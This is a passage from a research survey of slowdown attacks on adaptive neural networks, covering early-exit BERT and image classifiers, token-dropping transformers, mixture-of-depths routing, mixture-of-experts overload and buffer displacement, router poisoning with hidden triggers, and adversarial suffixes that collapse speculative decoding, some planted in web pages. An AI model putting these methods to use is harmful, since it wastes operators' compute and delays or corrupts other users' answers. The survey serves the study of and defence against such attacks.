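| MobileNet | 14 | 0.83 → 0.01 | 87% → 12% | 0.42 → 0.02 | 57% → 6% |
| MSDNet | 6 | 0.89 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% | 0.64 → 0.06 | 55% → 7% |

The networks lost between 90% and 100% of their efficacy, which is close to the worst possible outcome for the operator. The attack was weaker when Hong and colleagues limited the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, MSDNet kept an efficacy of 0.36 under one such limit and 0.52 under another.

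Older attacks, which are designed only to cause wrong answers, did not have this effect and often made the networks faster. One such attack, which targeted all of ResNet-56's exits together, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 1% but raised its efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82. The early exits gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the network stopped there instead of running its later layers.

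DeepSloth also greatly reduced accuracy, although it wasn't designed to. Hong and colleagues changed the attack's target from a uniform distribution over classes to one that slightly favoured the correct class. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 then kept 81% accuracy, but its efficacy was 0.02. An operator who monitored only the answers might not notice this version. When the target favoured a wrong class instead, accuracy fell to 4% and efficacy to 0.01.

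### Reusing one change, or borrowing another network

Creating a separate change for every image takes the attacker more computation than it adds for the victim, because it requires repeated forward and backward passes through the network. The attack is more worthwhile if the attacker can reuse its results.

A single pattern that Hong and colleagues added to every image worked much less well than changes tailored to each image. It lowered efficacy by 3% to 21%, compared with at most about 3% for random noise. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, efficacy fell from 0.77 to 0.62. Patterns built for one class of image, such as birds, lowered it more, to 0.47 on average.

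They also tried transfer attacks, building images on one network and using them against another. Images built on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but images built on VGG-16 lowered MSDNet's only from 0.89 to 0.87. When the substitute, the network used to build the images, had the same design as the target but only a tenth of its training images, the target's efficacy fell to 0.66. With half of the training images, it fell to 0.45. A substitute trained on a different set of images, with 100 classes instead of ten, lowered it to 0.63.

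Images built using MSDNet also affected SkipNet, which saves computation in a different way, without early exits. SkipNet's average saving fell from about 50% of the computation to 32%, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 37%. In these tests, the attacker needed the target network's own weights to remove nearly all of the saving.

### What "1.5 to 5 times" is relative to

Early exits let a small device handle easy images itself and send only hard ones to a larger network in the cloud. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet this way at its first exit. Normally the device sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the cloud. A round trip took about 11 ms, so the average delay was 0.5 ms for CIFAR-10 and 7.4 ms for Tiny ImageNet. Under attack, the device sent 96% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.97% of Tiny ImageNet images, and both average delays rose to about 11 ms.

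Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that the attack "amplifies the latency by 1.5-5×", which sounds like a comparison with the normal delay. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the baseline is instead the roughly 2 ms the attacker spends altering each image.

The main text of the original paper supports them. The average delay grew by about 10.5 ms on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 ms on Tiny ImageNet, or about 5 and 2 times the attacker's 2 ms, respectively. Compared with normal operation, the delay grew about 20-fold on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5-fold on Tiny ImageNet, where most images already went to the cloud without an attack. The usual reading therefore greatly understates the CIFAR-10 result. The confusion comes partly from the paper's appendix, where Hong and colleagues apply the same figure to the device's response time.

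Almost all of this delay is travel time to the cloud. The attack had to defeat only one exit. The experiment is better evidence about networks split between two machines than about the extra computation from running more layers on one.

### Opening gates and measuring energy

A network that skips layers has a separate gate for each one, and the attacker has to open them all. Pan and colleagues give each closed gate a penalty of

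λ × max(τ − G, 0)

where G is the gate's score, τ is the score at which the layer runs, and λ is that layer's share of the network's computation. The penalty vanishes once the gate opens. Two things got in the way of this simple version. The objective changed abruptly whenever a gate opened, and a change that opened one gate could close another. GradAuto limits the abrupt changes and adjusts each step so that it interferes less with gates that are already open. On average it recovered 100% of the saved computation, both in networks that skip whole layers and in networks that skip parts of a layer.

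These attacks need access to the network's internals. In *EREBA*, Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022) first tested whether an attacker without that access could build ILFO images on a substitute network instead. In just four of the 12 pairings of substitute and target, more than half of the images raised the target's computation and the average increase was also more than half of that on the substitute. In a few pairings, the images reduced the target's computation.

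The researchers measured how much energy the target network used for each image on a small Nvidia computer, repeating each measurement 20 times to reduce noise. They trained a second network to predict these measurements and used it to design the attack, which raised energy use by as much as 2,000%. If running the full network uses the most energy possible, an increase that large is possible only if the original image used less than 5% of that energy, so it is an extreme case. The attack works without the network's weights, but it needs energy readings for individual inputs, which a remote customer of a cloud service would not normally have.

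### Changing a few words

Attacks on text have to choose among whole substitutions or spelling changes, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can. In 2023, two groups adapted the uniform objective to text, using early-exit versions of BERT, a widely used language classifier, and related models. They tested on GLUE, a collection of short language tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another.

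Chen and colleagues tested their attack, SAME, on eight GLUE tasks, against models that exit when entropy is low and models that exit by patience. The attack could alter up to 10% of the words in an input. With the gates tuned to lose less than 2% of performance, it removed on average 75% of the savings from early exit in the entropy-based models and 85% in the patience-based ones.

On film reviews, for example, an entropy-based BERT normally ran 2.40 times as fast as the full network, but only 1.10 times as fast after word substitutions. The share of reviews that used at least 11 of the 12 layers rose from 3% to 77%, and accuracy fell from 90% to 64%. In one example, misspelling "but" as "bujt" hid the contrast between two halves of a review. A human reader can still follow the review, but Chen and colleagues think the early layers lost the clue that would have settled the answer.

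The disagreement term caused most of the attack's effect against patience. On a question-answer matching task, that term alone reduced the speedup from 1.58 to 1.11, and the complete attack reduced it to 1.10. Even when it could alter at most 3% of the words, the attack removed between 61% and 71% of the saving under the same tuning.

More layers gave little protection. The attack removed 89% of the saving from 24-layer models and 93% from comparable 12-layer models. RoBERTa, which has the same basic design as BERT but more extensive training, resisted better on several tasks, and Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training. Under attack, it still ran at least 1.5 times as fast as its full version on film reviews, but it lost almost all of its speedup on a test of grammatical acceptability.

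### Are complicated exit rules more vulnerable?

*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) compares three exit rules on up to seven GLUE tasks. DeeBERT checks entropy, PABEE counts agreements between exits, and PastFuture combines the predictions of earlier exits with estimates of what later exits will predict. The paper's attack, WAFFLE, searches for word substitutions that bring the early exits' predicted probabilities closer to uniform.

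They concluded that more complex rules are more vulnerable. They attribute this to the rules saving more computation by relying on consistency between exits, which the attack can also disrupt. The table averages their results for the stronger version of WAFFLE across the four tasks where they tested every rule.

| Exit rule | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Drop | Share of saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
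| DeeBERT (entropy) | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 63% |
| PABEE (patience) | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 68% |
| PastFuture (past and estimated future exits) | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 69% |

PastFuture's saving clearly fell the most, but it was also the largest to begin with. As a share of the original saving, the drops differ by only six percentage points across the three rules. Some of that difference may come from the underlying model, because DeeBERT ran on BERT while the other two ran on ALBERT, a more compact relative. Chen and colleagues judged entropy and patience rules equally vulnerable. It seems safer to conclude that a more complex exit rule offers no protection than that it makes a network much more vulnerable.

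WAFFLE also reduced accuracy. On the question-and-answer task, PastFuture's accuracy fell from 92% to 58%. Some of the altered sentences had lost their original meaning, which makes the errors less surprising. For example, a sentence about Mount Olympus began with "Install Olympus" after the attack. Others were only ungrammatical. "I'll task on it if me can" took all 12 layers, while the correct sentence had taken seven.

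Coalson and colleagues found that 84 of 100 successful WAFFLE examples had a mismatch between subject and verb, and 31 had a changed name. They saw no relation between the number of altered words and the number of extra layers. Bad grammar cannot fully explain the slowdown, because attacks designed to cause wrong answers produced similar errors but usually slowed the network much less. They suspect that those attacks raise confidence in a wrong label, while WAFFLE lowers confidence in every label.

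### Text attacks without the weights

The stronger version of WAFFLE needs the model's predictions at every exit, though not its weights. The operator of a public service would have no reason to reveal those predictions, so Coalson and colleagues also tested attackers with less access.

- **Same design and exit rule, separately trained.** Sentences built on one PastFuture model lowered another's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.25 on a task about whether one sentence implies another. This was roughly half as effective as a direct attack.
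- **Same underlying model, different exit rule.** Sentences built against patience lowered PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.29.
- **Different underlying model, same exit rule.** Sentences built on BERT barely affected ALBERT, whose efficacy went from 0.22 to 0.21.

In these tests, knowing the underlying model helped the attacker much more than knowing the exit rule. Chen and colleagues found that both mattered. Adversarial sentences made for other models removed 10% to 55% of the computation saved by early exit in a BERT model that uses entropy to decide when to stop.

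An attacker can also look for a trigger, a word that slows the model down when added to any input. Coalson and colleagues tried 1,000 random words on a sample of film reviews and picked the one that caused the most slowdown. Adding that word, "unable", to the start of every review lowered efficacy by 9%, and repeating it lowered efficacy by 18%. The effect is modest, but the attack takes almost no effort to reuse.

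*SlowBERT* (2023) infers the exit layer from how long a model takes to respond. An outsider can get response times more easily than energy readings or the predictions at each exit, although other customers' requests could make the timing harder to interpret.

### Confidence that oscillates between layers

In *Understanding, Uncovering, and Mitigating the Causes of Inference Slowdown for Language Models*, Varma, Numanoglu and colleagues (2024) found that the slowdown differs in an important way between images and language, and that it sometimes does not occur. Gu and colleagues report that the study traced slowdown in early-exit BERT to confidence that oscillates from layer to layer.

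If the threshold is 0.9 and the confidence at successive exits is 0.70, 0.88, 0.60 and 0.85, the network nearly stops twice but continues both times. If the top class changes along with the confidence, the change also resets a patience counter. Unattacked language models sometimes behave similarly, as Llama did in the LayerSkip example when its top guess changed and then changed back. An attacker may therefore only need to amplify an existing instability, though researchers have not tested this in such a model.

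According to the same summary, Varma and colleagues also found that attacks designed to cause wrong answers slow BERT down. The SAME and WAFFLE papers had dismissed such attacks as ineffective. Coalson and colleagues' own results suggest that the effect depends on the exit rule. On the question-and-answer task, one such attack lowered DeeBERT's efficacy only from 0.35 to 0.33, but cut PastFuture's from 0.50 to 0.19.

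### Later work: poisoned training and shared queues

By 2023, researchers had shown that someone who can inspect an early-exit classifier can undo most of its computational savings. Later work has looked more at other ways to deliver the attack and at who bears the burden of the extra computation.

Gu and colleagues describe an attack that poisons an early-exit network's training, which prevents early exits and makes each layer use more resources. The network is then slow even on unaltered inputs. The method extends earlier work on ordinary networks. In that work, an attacker who controlled 5% to 15% of the training updates raised energy use by up to 1.57 times on simulated hardware, while accuracy stayed within three percentage points of normal.

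A developer who measured average depth before release would probably notice if the network had stopped exiting early. A hidden trigger that increased depth would be harder to find, because tests would miss it unless they happened to include it. Gu and colleagues also describe a similar attack on ordinary networks, which raises energy use only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose and leaves performance on other inputs intact.

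*GateDrain* (2026) applies the confidence attack to systems in which many devices share one cloud model. Each altered input that a device cannot answer confidently joins a shared queue for the cloud model, so the attacker can also delay other people's requests. These delays could do more harm than the extra computation, or none at all. Gu and colleagues stress that the harm depends on spare capacity, time limits and how the system handles late answers, and most attack studies measure only the model.

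Another attack, AntiNODE, targets networks that repeat a numerical calculation until it is accurate enough. Its altered inputs took 335% longer to process than normal ones. As in looped transformers, the input affects how many times a calculation repeats, though these networks are not language models.

### From one label to a long text

The networks in these experiments are very small by current standards. Standard BERT has 110 million parameters, and the deepest language models that Chen and colleagues attacked had 24 layers. The networks assigned each input a single label, usually from two or three options. Chen and colleagues note that they did not test text generation, and Coalson and colleagues leave open whether input-adaptive methods are feasible for large language models.

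An attack on a text classifier has to work only once, on gates that process the altered words themselves. A language model that writes 2,000 tokens goes through its gates 2,000 times, and each new token changes the text that the next exit decision depends on. A prompt that prevents an early exit on the first token may have no effect on the hundredth. To increase total computation substantially, the attack would have to keep working through much of the answer. Making a single token use every layer is much easier, since some tokens in ordinary text already do.

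The experiments also don't show what a network can do with the layers it is forced to run. DeepSloth's standard version made VGG-16 run every layer on nearly every CIFAR-10 image, but the network misclassified 87% of the images. With the accuracy-preserving version, the network's accuracy was 81%, compared with 88% when it used early exits on unaltered images. Neither result suggests that the additional layers were useful, and nobody tested whether a network could use them for a second task while producing its normal answer.

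## Do mixture-of-depths and other token routers resist these attacks?

Mixture-of-depths models resist slowdown attacks as long as each block processes a fixed number of tokens. An attacker can influence which tokens a block processes but not how many. An early-exit network has no such limit because it tests each input separately to determine whether it can exit early, so an attacker can make every input fail the test. Mixture-of-depths models lose some of their protection when they generate text, because a separate test for each token then replaces the fixed limit.

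### 1,000 tokens and 125 places

In the 32-block model from the first section, 16 blocks process every token, and the other 16 have routers and a capacity of 12.5%. With a 1,000-token text, each routed block processes 125 tokens. If we count one token passing through one block as a block run, the model does 16 × 1,000 + 16 × 125 = 18,000 block runs. It does the same number for every text of that length, whatever the text contains.

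Suppose that 100 of the tokens come from a web page written by an attacker, and the other 900 are a user's question and a document to summarise. If the router selected tokens from both groups at the same rate, the attacker's tokens would get 12 or 13 places in each routed block. If the attacker finds wording that gives all 100 tokens the highest scores, those tokens take 100 places and leave 25 for the other 900, so the block processes 2.8% of the 900 instead of 12.5%.

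The operator's bill does not change, but the answer may get worse. Raposo and colleagues point out that when a token skips a block, later tokens cannot attend to it there. Most of the user's words would therefore be missing from attention in the routed blocks, although the other 16 blocks would still process all of them. A fixed capacity also does not limit the depth of a single token, since routers can select the same token in every block.

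### A cut-off instead of a count

While the model reads a prompt, the software could count places, because all the prompt's tokens already exist. During generation, the fixed cut-off described in the first section replaces the count, and the total rises with the number of tokens that pass it:

| Tokens that pass in each routed block | Total block runs | Compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 18,000 | 1.00 |
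| 250 | 20,000 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 24,000 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1.78 |

The total stays below double because half of the blocks were already processing every token. This holds even for attention, where the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, a routed block would go from 125² = 15,625 pairs to a million, 64 times as many, but each unrouted block was already handling a million. A model with a 12.5% router in front of every block could in principle do eight times its normal work. However, Raposo and colleagues found that models performed well only if they alternated routed and unrouted blocks.

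The small network that can replace the count is 97% accurate on ordinary text, where predicting "skip" for every token would already be 87.5% accurate. The 97% figure does not cover text written to mislead the network.

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) brings the same choice to looped transformers. Under one of its rules, each loop processes a fixed share of the tokens. With three loops the shares are 3/3, 2/3 and 1/3, so 1,000 tokens always use 2,000 loops in total. A token that misses the second loop cannot enter the third, so displacing it does more harm than in mixture-of-depths, where a token that skips one block can still enter the next. The rule also depends on later tokens, so it needs a similar substitute during generation.

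Under the other rule, the router assigns each token one, two or three loops in a single decision before looping begins. Training can encourage an even spread, but the rule would still let every token in an unusual text have three loops, for a total of 3,000. If the loop cap is N and training spreads tokens evenly, the average is (N + 1)/2 loops per token, so an attack could multiply the total by at most 2N/(N + 1), which is also always less than 2.

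### The closest published attacks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a slowdown attack on mixture-of-depths or mixture-of-recursions. *Energy-Latency Attacks* lists 25 attacks, none on either design. In June 2025, Rathnasuriya and Yang wrote that researchers had not yet systematically examined mixture-of-experts models and gated transformers. In 2026, Gu and colleagues described attacks on models that drop tokens and on mixture-of-experts models, but none on models that route tokens around a block. Nobody has reported a failed attack on mixture-of-depths or mixture-of-recursions either, so the lack of published attacks does not show that these designs are safe.

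The nearest experiments are on vision transformers. These networks cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token, so a standard 224 × 224 image becomes 196 tokens plus one extra, the class token, from which the network reads its answer. Some versions save work by dropping patches that seem unimportant. Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked three ways of doing this:

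- **A-ViT** adds up a halting score for each token, layer by layer, and drops the token when the total gets close to 1. The attack pushes the scores towards zero.
- **AdaViT** has a small decision network in each block from the second onward, which gives a yes or no for every token. It also decides whether to run parts of the block. The attack pushes every decision towards yes.
- **ATS** scores tokens mainly by how much attention the class token pays to them, then picks tokens at evenly spaced points along the running total of the scores. The attack makes the scores equal.

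Equal scores defeat ATS, which saves computation by counting a token only once even if it picks that token several times. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and ATS picks the tokens where the running total of the scores reaches 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The first three points fall on the first token and the last falls on the third, so ATS keeps two tokens. If every score is 0.25, each point falls on a different token and ATS keeps all four.

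The attack also has a term that keeps the network's predictions close to the original ones. It could change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, twice the DeepSloth limit. SlowFormer, another attack on the same three methods, trains a single patch of pixels and pastes it onto every image. According to Gu and colleagues, the patch can be as small as 2% of the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) compares the two attacks. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations per image, in billions. A network that drops no tokens needs 4.6 billion.

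| Method | DeSparsify | Saving removed | SlowFormer | Saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ViT | 3.57 → 4.60 | 100% | 3.70 → 4.60 | 100% |
| ATS | 3.09 → 4.20 | 74% | 3.10 → 4.00 | 60% |
| AdaViT | 2.25 → 3.27 | 44% | 2.25 → 3.20 | 40% |

DeSparsify lowered the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point or less, while SlowFormer's patch lowered it by more than 76%. An operator who monitored only the networks' answers would easily notice SlowFormer but probably miss DeSparsify.

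In *DeSparsify*, the attack on ATS increased operations by 36%, which removed 74% of the saving. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 74% as the increase in operations. Energy use rose by 72%, from 2,663 to 4,595 millijoules, but running time rose by only 8%. The full network without ATS used 3,020 millijoules, so the ATS network under attack used about 50% more energy than the full network. The full network was also faster than the ATS version even on ordinary images, because the sampling step takes time. The other two methods set dropped tokens to zero but still carry them through the calculation, so their savings, and the attack's effect on them, are only theoretical.

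The attack was less effective when it added the same faint pattern to every image instead of tailoring the change to each one, removing only 14% to 25% of the saving. Changes made for one dropping method had little effect on most of the others, but a change trained against all three at once removed 50% of the saving for ATS, 38% for AdaViT and 93% for A-ViT.

### What the image results imply for mixture-of-depths

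Yehezkel and colleagues also tested a limit much like a fixed capacity, capping the tokens in each block at the average number that the block used on ordinary images. With the cap, ATS needed 3.17 billion operations under attack instead of 4.20 billion, compared with 3.09 billion on unaltered images. The cap did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images. This experiment is the best available evidence that capping the number of tokens limits total computation under attack.

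The A-ViT result is the most relevant to mixture-of-depths with a cut-off, since both methods compare a simple learned score for each token with a fixed number. A-ViT reads its score from a single neuron, and Yehezkel and colleagues blame this for its complete failure. They suggest that gates with more parameters are harder to fool. If they are right, a mixture-of-depths router should be easy to fool, because it is a single weighted sum.

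But three methods are a small sample to generalise from, and AdaViT's better result has another explanation. AdaViT used no tokens in blocks 4, 10 and 12 even on ordinary images, and the attack could not make it use any there. In the other blocks, the attack pushed token use to the maximum. If some mixture-of-depths routers make nearly the same decision for every input, their decisions may be just as hard to change, but those routers would also not be very adaptive.

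In *Attention Is All You Need For Mixture-of-Depths Routing*, Gadhikar, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) replace the router with the attention map of the preceding layer, which resembles the scores in ATS. An attacker could probably influence those scores in much the same way, but making them equal would not increase the number of tokens processed. A block with 125 places would still process 125 tokens, whereas equal scores add tokens in ATS only because it would otherwise pick some tokens repeatedly.

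### Language models that skip words

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *No-Skim*, attacked BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that drop unimportant tokens. A small network in each layer predicts whether to keep each token. The researchers attacked only this adaptive kind of model because its computation varies with the text, unlike older schemes that always drop a fixed share of tokens. Their choice is consistent with the capacity argument but does not test it.

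The attack finds the word that most affects how many tokens the model keeps, tries replacing it or inserting characters, chooses the most effective edit and repeats. The table shows the average share of tokens kept across all layers after five character-insertion edits by an attacker with full access to the model.

| Model and task | Before | After | Saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 46% | 67% | 40% |
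| RoBERTa, film reviews | 34% | 44% | 15% |
| BERT, matching news sentences | 56% | 74% | 42% |
| RoBERTa, matching news sentences | 51% | 75% | 49% |

Zhang and colleagues say that the attack increased the share of tokens kept by 145%, but BERT would then have kept 112% of its tokens on film reviews, which is impossible. The measured share rose to 147% of its original value, an increase of 47%, so they probably confused a rise to a percentage of the original with a rise by that percentage. Gu and colleagues report a two- to threefold rise in the amount of arithmetic, which is also hard to reconcile with these measurements.

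The edits were noticeable because the film reviews averaged only 25 tokens. They also reduced BERT's accuracy from 90% to 75% on the film reviews and from 85% to 39% on the news task. However, an attacker did not need access to the model's internals. Running time per token rose with the share of tokens kept, and when the researchers guided the search by timing alone, BERT still kept 62% of its tokens on film reviews.

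This result carries over to mixture-of-depths better than the image results do, because the attacker has to work with words and the gate evaluates each token separately. But these classifiers process a finished text and output one label, whereas the routers in a mixture-of-depths model that is writing an answer evaluate the model's own words, which an attacker can influence only through the prompt.

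### When the total is fixed but the work piles up

An attack can delay a mixture-of-experts model without adding any arithmetic. Each layer contains several alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available model, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Every token takes the same amount of computation, but large deployments put different experts on different processors (GPUs), and all the GPUs have to wait for the busiest one to finish.

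Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RepetitionCurse*, exploited this with prompts that repeat one token thousands of times. The copies have almost identical hidden states, so the router sends nearly all of them to the same experts. The attacker needs no access to the model, and almost any token works if each expert has its own GPU. If D is the number of GPUs, E the number of experts on each and k the number each token uses, the busiest GPU can get at most

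min(k, E) / (k/D)

times its fair share of the work. For Mixtral on eight GPUs, that is 1/(2/8) = 4.

On the researchers' eight GPUs, Mixtral took 1.61 times as long to produce its first token when half of the prompts in a batch were attacks, and 2.48 times as long when all of them were. The attack caused a larger slowdown when a model was spread over more GPUs. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per token, slowed by a factor of 1.22 on eight GPUs and 2.15 on 32.

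The often-quoted 3.06-times slowdown for Mixtral comes from a separate test on a commercial service. Huang and colleagues sent it 100 attack prompts and 100 normal ones, each 20,000 tokens long. The average wait was 5.3 seconds for normal prompts and 25.8 seconds for attack prompts, a factor of 4.9, and 3.06 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Outsiders cannot see the service's routing or hardware, so they cannot tell how much of the delay came from overloaded experts. The factor of 2.48 from the researchers' own machines is better evidence that overloaded experts cause delay.

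An attacker who can tamper with the model does not need such conspicuous prompts. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) describes a released model in which only the routers are poisoned. A secret trigger sends 92% to 96% of token assignments to experts the attacker chose. The slowest waits for a first token were 1.43 times as long as with ordinary traffic. Training the router on triggered text alone also drew ordinary text to the same experts, which might have exposed the attack. The method therefore includes extra steps to keep ordinary routing close to normal.

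These delays don't carry over to a plain mixture-of-depths model, because each token either goes through a routed block or skips it, and there are no experts on separate GPUs. They could affect the designs Raposo and colleagues tried that combine mixture-of-depths with experts. The repetition trick might also work on a model that routes tokens by a score cut-off. Copies of one token should get similar router scores, so nearly all of them would pass or nearly all would skip, and an attacker could try different tokens until one passed. If the block instead accepts a fixed number of tokens, at most 125 out of 1,000 copies would still get through. A poisoned router could also raise scores whenever a trigger appeared. Nobody has tested either idea on mixture-of-depths.

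### One user's tokens can displace another's

A hard limit on how many tokens are accepted creates a different weakness. Some mixture-of-experts systems give each expert a buffer that holds a limited number of tokens from a batch, and tokens that arrive after the buffer is full skip that expert. A batch often contains prompts from several users. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, showed that one user can change another user's answer by filling these buffers.

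The experiment ran eight prompts of 12 tokens each through Mixtral, 96 tokens in all. Each token uses two of the eight experts, so an even split would give each expert 24 tokens, and each expert's buffer could hold 38. The victim's prompt asked for 1 + 1, and the model's most likely answer was "2", with a probability of 26%. The attacker wrote the other seven prompts and changed words in them at random, keeping any change that made "2" less likely relative to the most likely wrong answer.

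At the start, the attacker's tokens filled 37 of the 38 places at one expert, and the victim's token had the last place. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38. The victim's token skipped that expert, and the most likely answer became "1". When Hayes and colleagues reused the seven prompts against two other sums, one of those answers also changed.

The researchers call this a toy demonstration, and the conditions favored the attacker. Mixtral does not normally have buffers, so the researchers added them. The attacker controlled every other prompt in the batch, placed the victim's prompt last and could see the model's output scores. The attack failed when the buffer could hold at least half of the batch's tokens, when the victim's prompt came first, and when the order was random. The demonstration shows that the weakness exists, but not that it would be easy to exploit in a real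 service.

Mixture-of-depths avoids this problem in its published form because Raposo and colleagues apply the capacity to each sequence separately. Tokens from different users never compete, though tokens from a hostile web page can still compete with those in the question of the user who opened it. The separation could disappear if an operator tried to restore the fixed total during generation. A server generating answers for 64 users processes one new token per user at each step. To keep to 12.5%, it could send the eight highest-scoring tokens through each routed block and have the other 56 skip it. The amount of computation would be predictable again, but a user whose tokens scored highly would take computation away from everyone else in the batch.

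## What is known about language models that generate text or loop?

The attacks on early-exit classifiers worked partly because those networks normally skipped much of their computation, in some cases more than three quarters. Recent language models seem able to skip much less, at least without retraining for early exit, so an attack can add less computation. Looped models could skip more in principle, but in tests from 2026 several of them ran nearly all their loops even without an attack.

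### How much early exit still saves

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated how much early exit could save in open models as released. They used an oracle, a gate with information that no real gate could have. For each new token, the model runs all its layers. The oracle turns each layer's hidden state into scores for the whole vocabulary and picks the earliest layer whose scores reach a threshold of similarity to the final layer's. The next token then comes from that layer. For each model and test, the researchers set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five percentage points of accuracy.

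They used 100 questions each from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
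| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

The suitability score combines the two things that an exit needs. For an exit at layer ℓ of L, it is

S^α × ((L − ℓ)/L)^(1−α)

where S is the similarity to the final layer, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α sets how much similarity counts relative to skipped layers. With α = 0.5, an exit halfway up the stack with a similarity of 0.72 scores √(0.72 × 0.5) = 0.6. Wei and colleagues average this over every layer except the last.

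They conclude that newer models are less suited to early exit. That holds for Llama, but GPT-OSS-20B, a 2025 model, has the highest score and the largest savings in the table. It is also a mixture-of-experts model, a type they found less suitable in a separate comparison. The evidence for a decline over time is therefore mixed, but there is much stronger evidence that none of these models saves a lot under this test.

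The figures that Wei and colleagues call an upper bound apply only to gates that require similar scores across the vocabulary. Fan and colleagues found that the top prediction of Llama 2 7B first matched its final prediction at layer 21 of 32 on average. If the model always outputs its top prediction, an oracle that exited at the first match would skip about a third of the layers and produce the same text. Retraining can also help. The version of Llama 3 8B that Elhoushi and colleagues trained for early exit scores 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the original.

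If a model normally skips a share s of its layers, forcing it to run them all multiplies the layers used by 1/(1 − s). This factor is 1.08 for GPT-OSS-20B on MMLU and 1.002 for Llama 3 8B. The early-exit BERT that Chen and colleagues attacked ran 2.40 times as fast as its full version on film reviews, so forcing it to full depth could slow it much more. Shallow computation also gives little protection in a language model that skips so few layers, because most of its tokens already run close to full depth.

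### Attacks on speculative decoding

Many operators speed up language models with speculative decoding instead. It works like LayerSkip's drafting and checking, except that a separate small model usually writes the draft and the large target model checks it. The output is statistically the same as the target model's, but the speed depends on how often the two models agree.

Early rejections cost the most, because each one discards the rest of the draft. If rᵢ is the chance that the check accepts draft token i once it has accepted all the earlier ones, the expected number of accepted tokens is

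r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + …

With four drafted tokens and a 0.8 chance of accepting each, the target model accepts 2.36 on average. It also adds one token of its own, so each pass yields 3.36 tokens. If an attacker lowers the chance to 0.4, a pass yields only 1.65 tokens, and the target model needs about twice as many passes for the same text.

*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) uses a five-token suffix to get more of the draft model's tokens rejected. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the target model gives it p, the token is accepted with probability min(1, p/q). A token with q = 0.6 and p = 0.15 is therefore accepted a quarter of the time. The search looks for suffixes that make the draft model overconfident in such tokens, with a penalty for changing the target model's predictions. It requires white-box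 access to both models.

The main test used a Qwen2.5 target model with 14 billion parameters and a draft model with half a billion. On GSM8K, the suffix raised the mean time per answer by 62.3%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds. The target accepted 3.68 tokens per check instead of 6.03, while accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. A random suffix raised the time by 16% and lowered accuracy more.

Some of the extra time came from longer answers rather than rejected drafts. On GSM8K, generation speed fell from 81.19 to 51.91 tokens per second, which by itself accounts for a 56% increase in time, so the answers must also have grown about 4% longer. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the same suffix increased the time by 141.8%, but the fall in speed accounts for only a 44% increase. The rest implies outputs about 68% longer, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 83%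 to 68%. The GSM8K result is the cleaner measure of the attack's effect on speculative decoding because output length changed much less.

Other groups found the same weakness. *Mistletoe* (2026) reports an attack that reduced the speedup of the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model on GSM8K from 5.47 times to 1.83 times. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) put the suffix inside a document or web page that someone else's application processes, and used the same suffix for every input of a given task. Across seven kinds of speculative decoding, their main attack reduced the speedup by 12% to 37%, depending on the task, when the model always picked the most likely next token. In the worst case, the target model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. When the attackers tried to preserve answer quality, they lost most of the slowdown.

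These attacks increase computation without giving any token more depth. As in LayerSkip, each accepted token gets one full-depth check, however many drafts fail. Later tokens do not use anything computed for the discarded ones, so the extra passes do not form a longer chain of hidden reasoning. At worst, the target model runs one pass per token, as it would without speculative decoding, and the drafting is wasted.

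### How Huginn and Ouro decide when to stop

An attack on a looped model's stopping rule could increase both the model's depth and the computation it uses. Huginn and Ouro, the best-known open looped models, use quite different stopping rules.

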